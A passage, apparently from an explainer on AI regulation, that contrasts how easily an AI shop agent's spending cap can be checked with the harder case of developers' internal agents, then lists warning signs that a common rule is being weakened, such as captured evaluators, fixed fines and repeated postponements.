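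A limit such as the shop agent's spending cap should be easier to check than the claims METR examined, because an evaluator can read bank records without having to work out the model's goals. Limits on a developer's internal agents are harder to check, because those agents may leave no records with anyone but the developer.

### Warning signs

Someone who watches a common rule after it takes effect should worry about any of the following.

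- Developers choose their own evaluators, and the strict ones lose clients.
- Evaluators need a developer's permission to show their evidence to the regulator.
- The regulator hands more of the checking to developers each year while its own staff stays the same size.
- The maximum fine is a fixed sum, and the largest developer now earns it back in hours.
- A federal law cancels state limits before its own limits apply, or bars officials from tightening them later.
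- Lawmakers postpone a duty for a second time, or do so without saying what has to be ready first.
- Exempt developers, or products built on downloaded models, take a growing share of customers.
- Officials cite foreign competition as the reason to relax a limit but have no figures on customers lost because of it.
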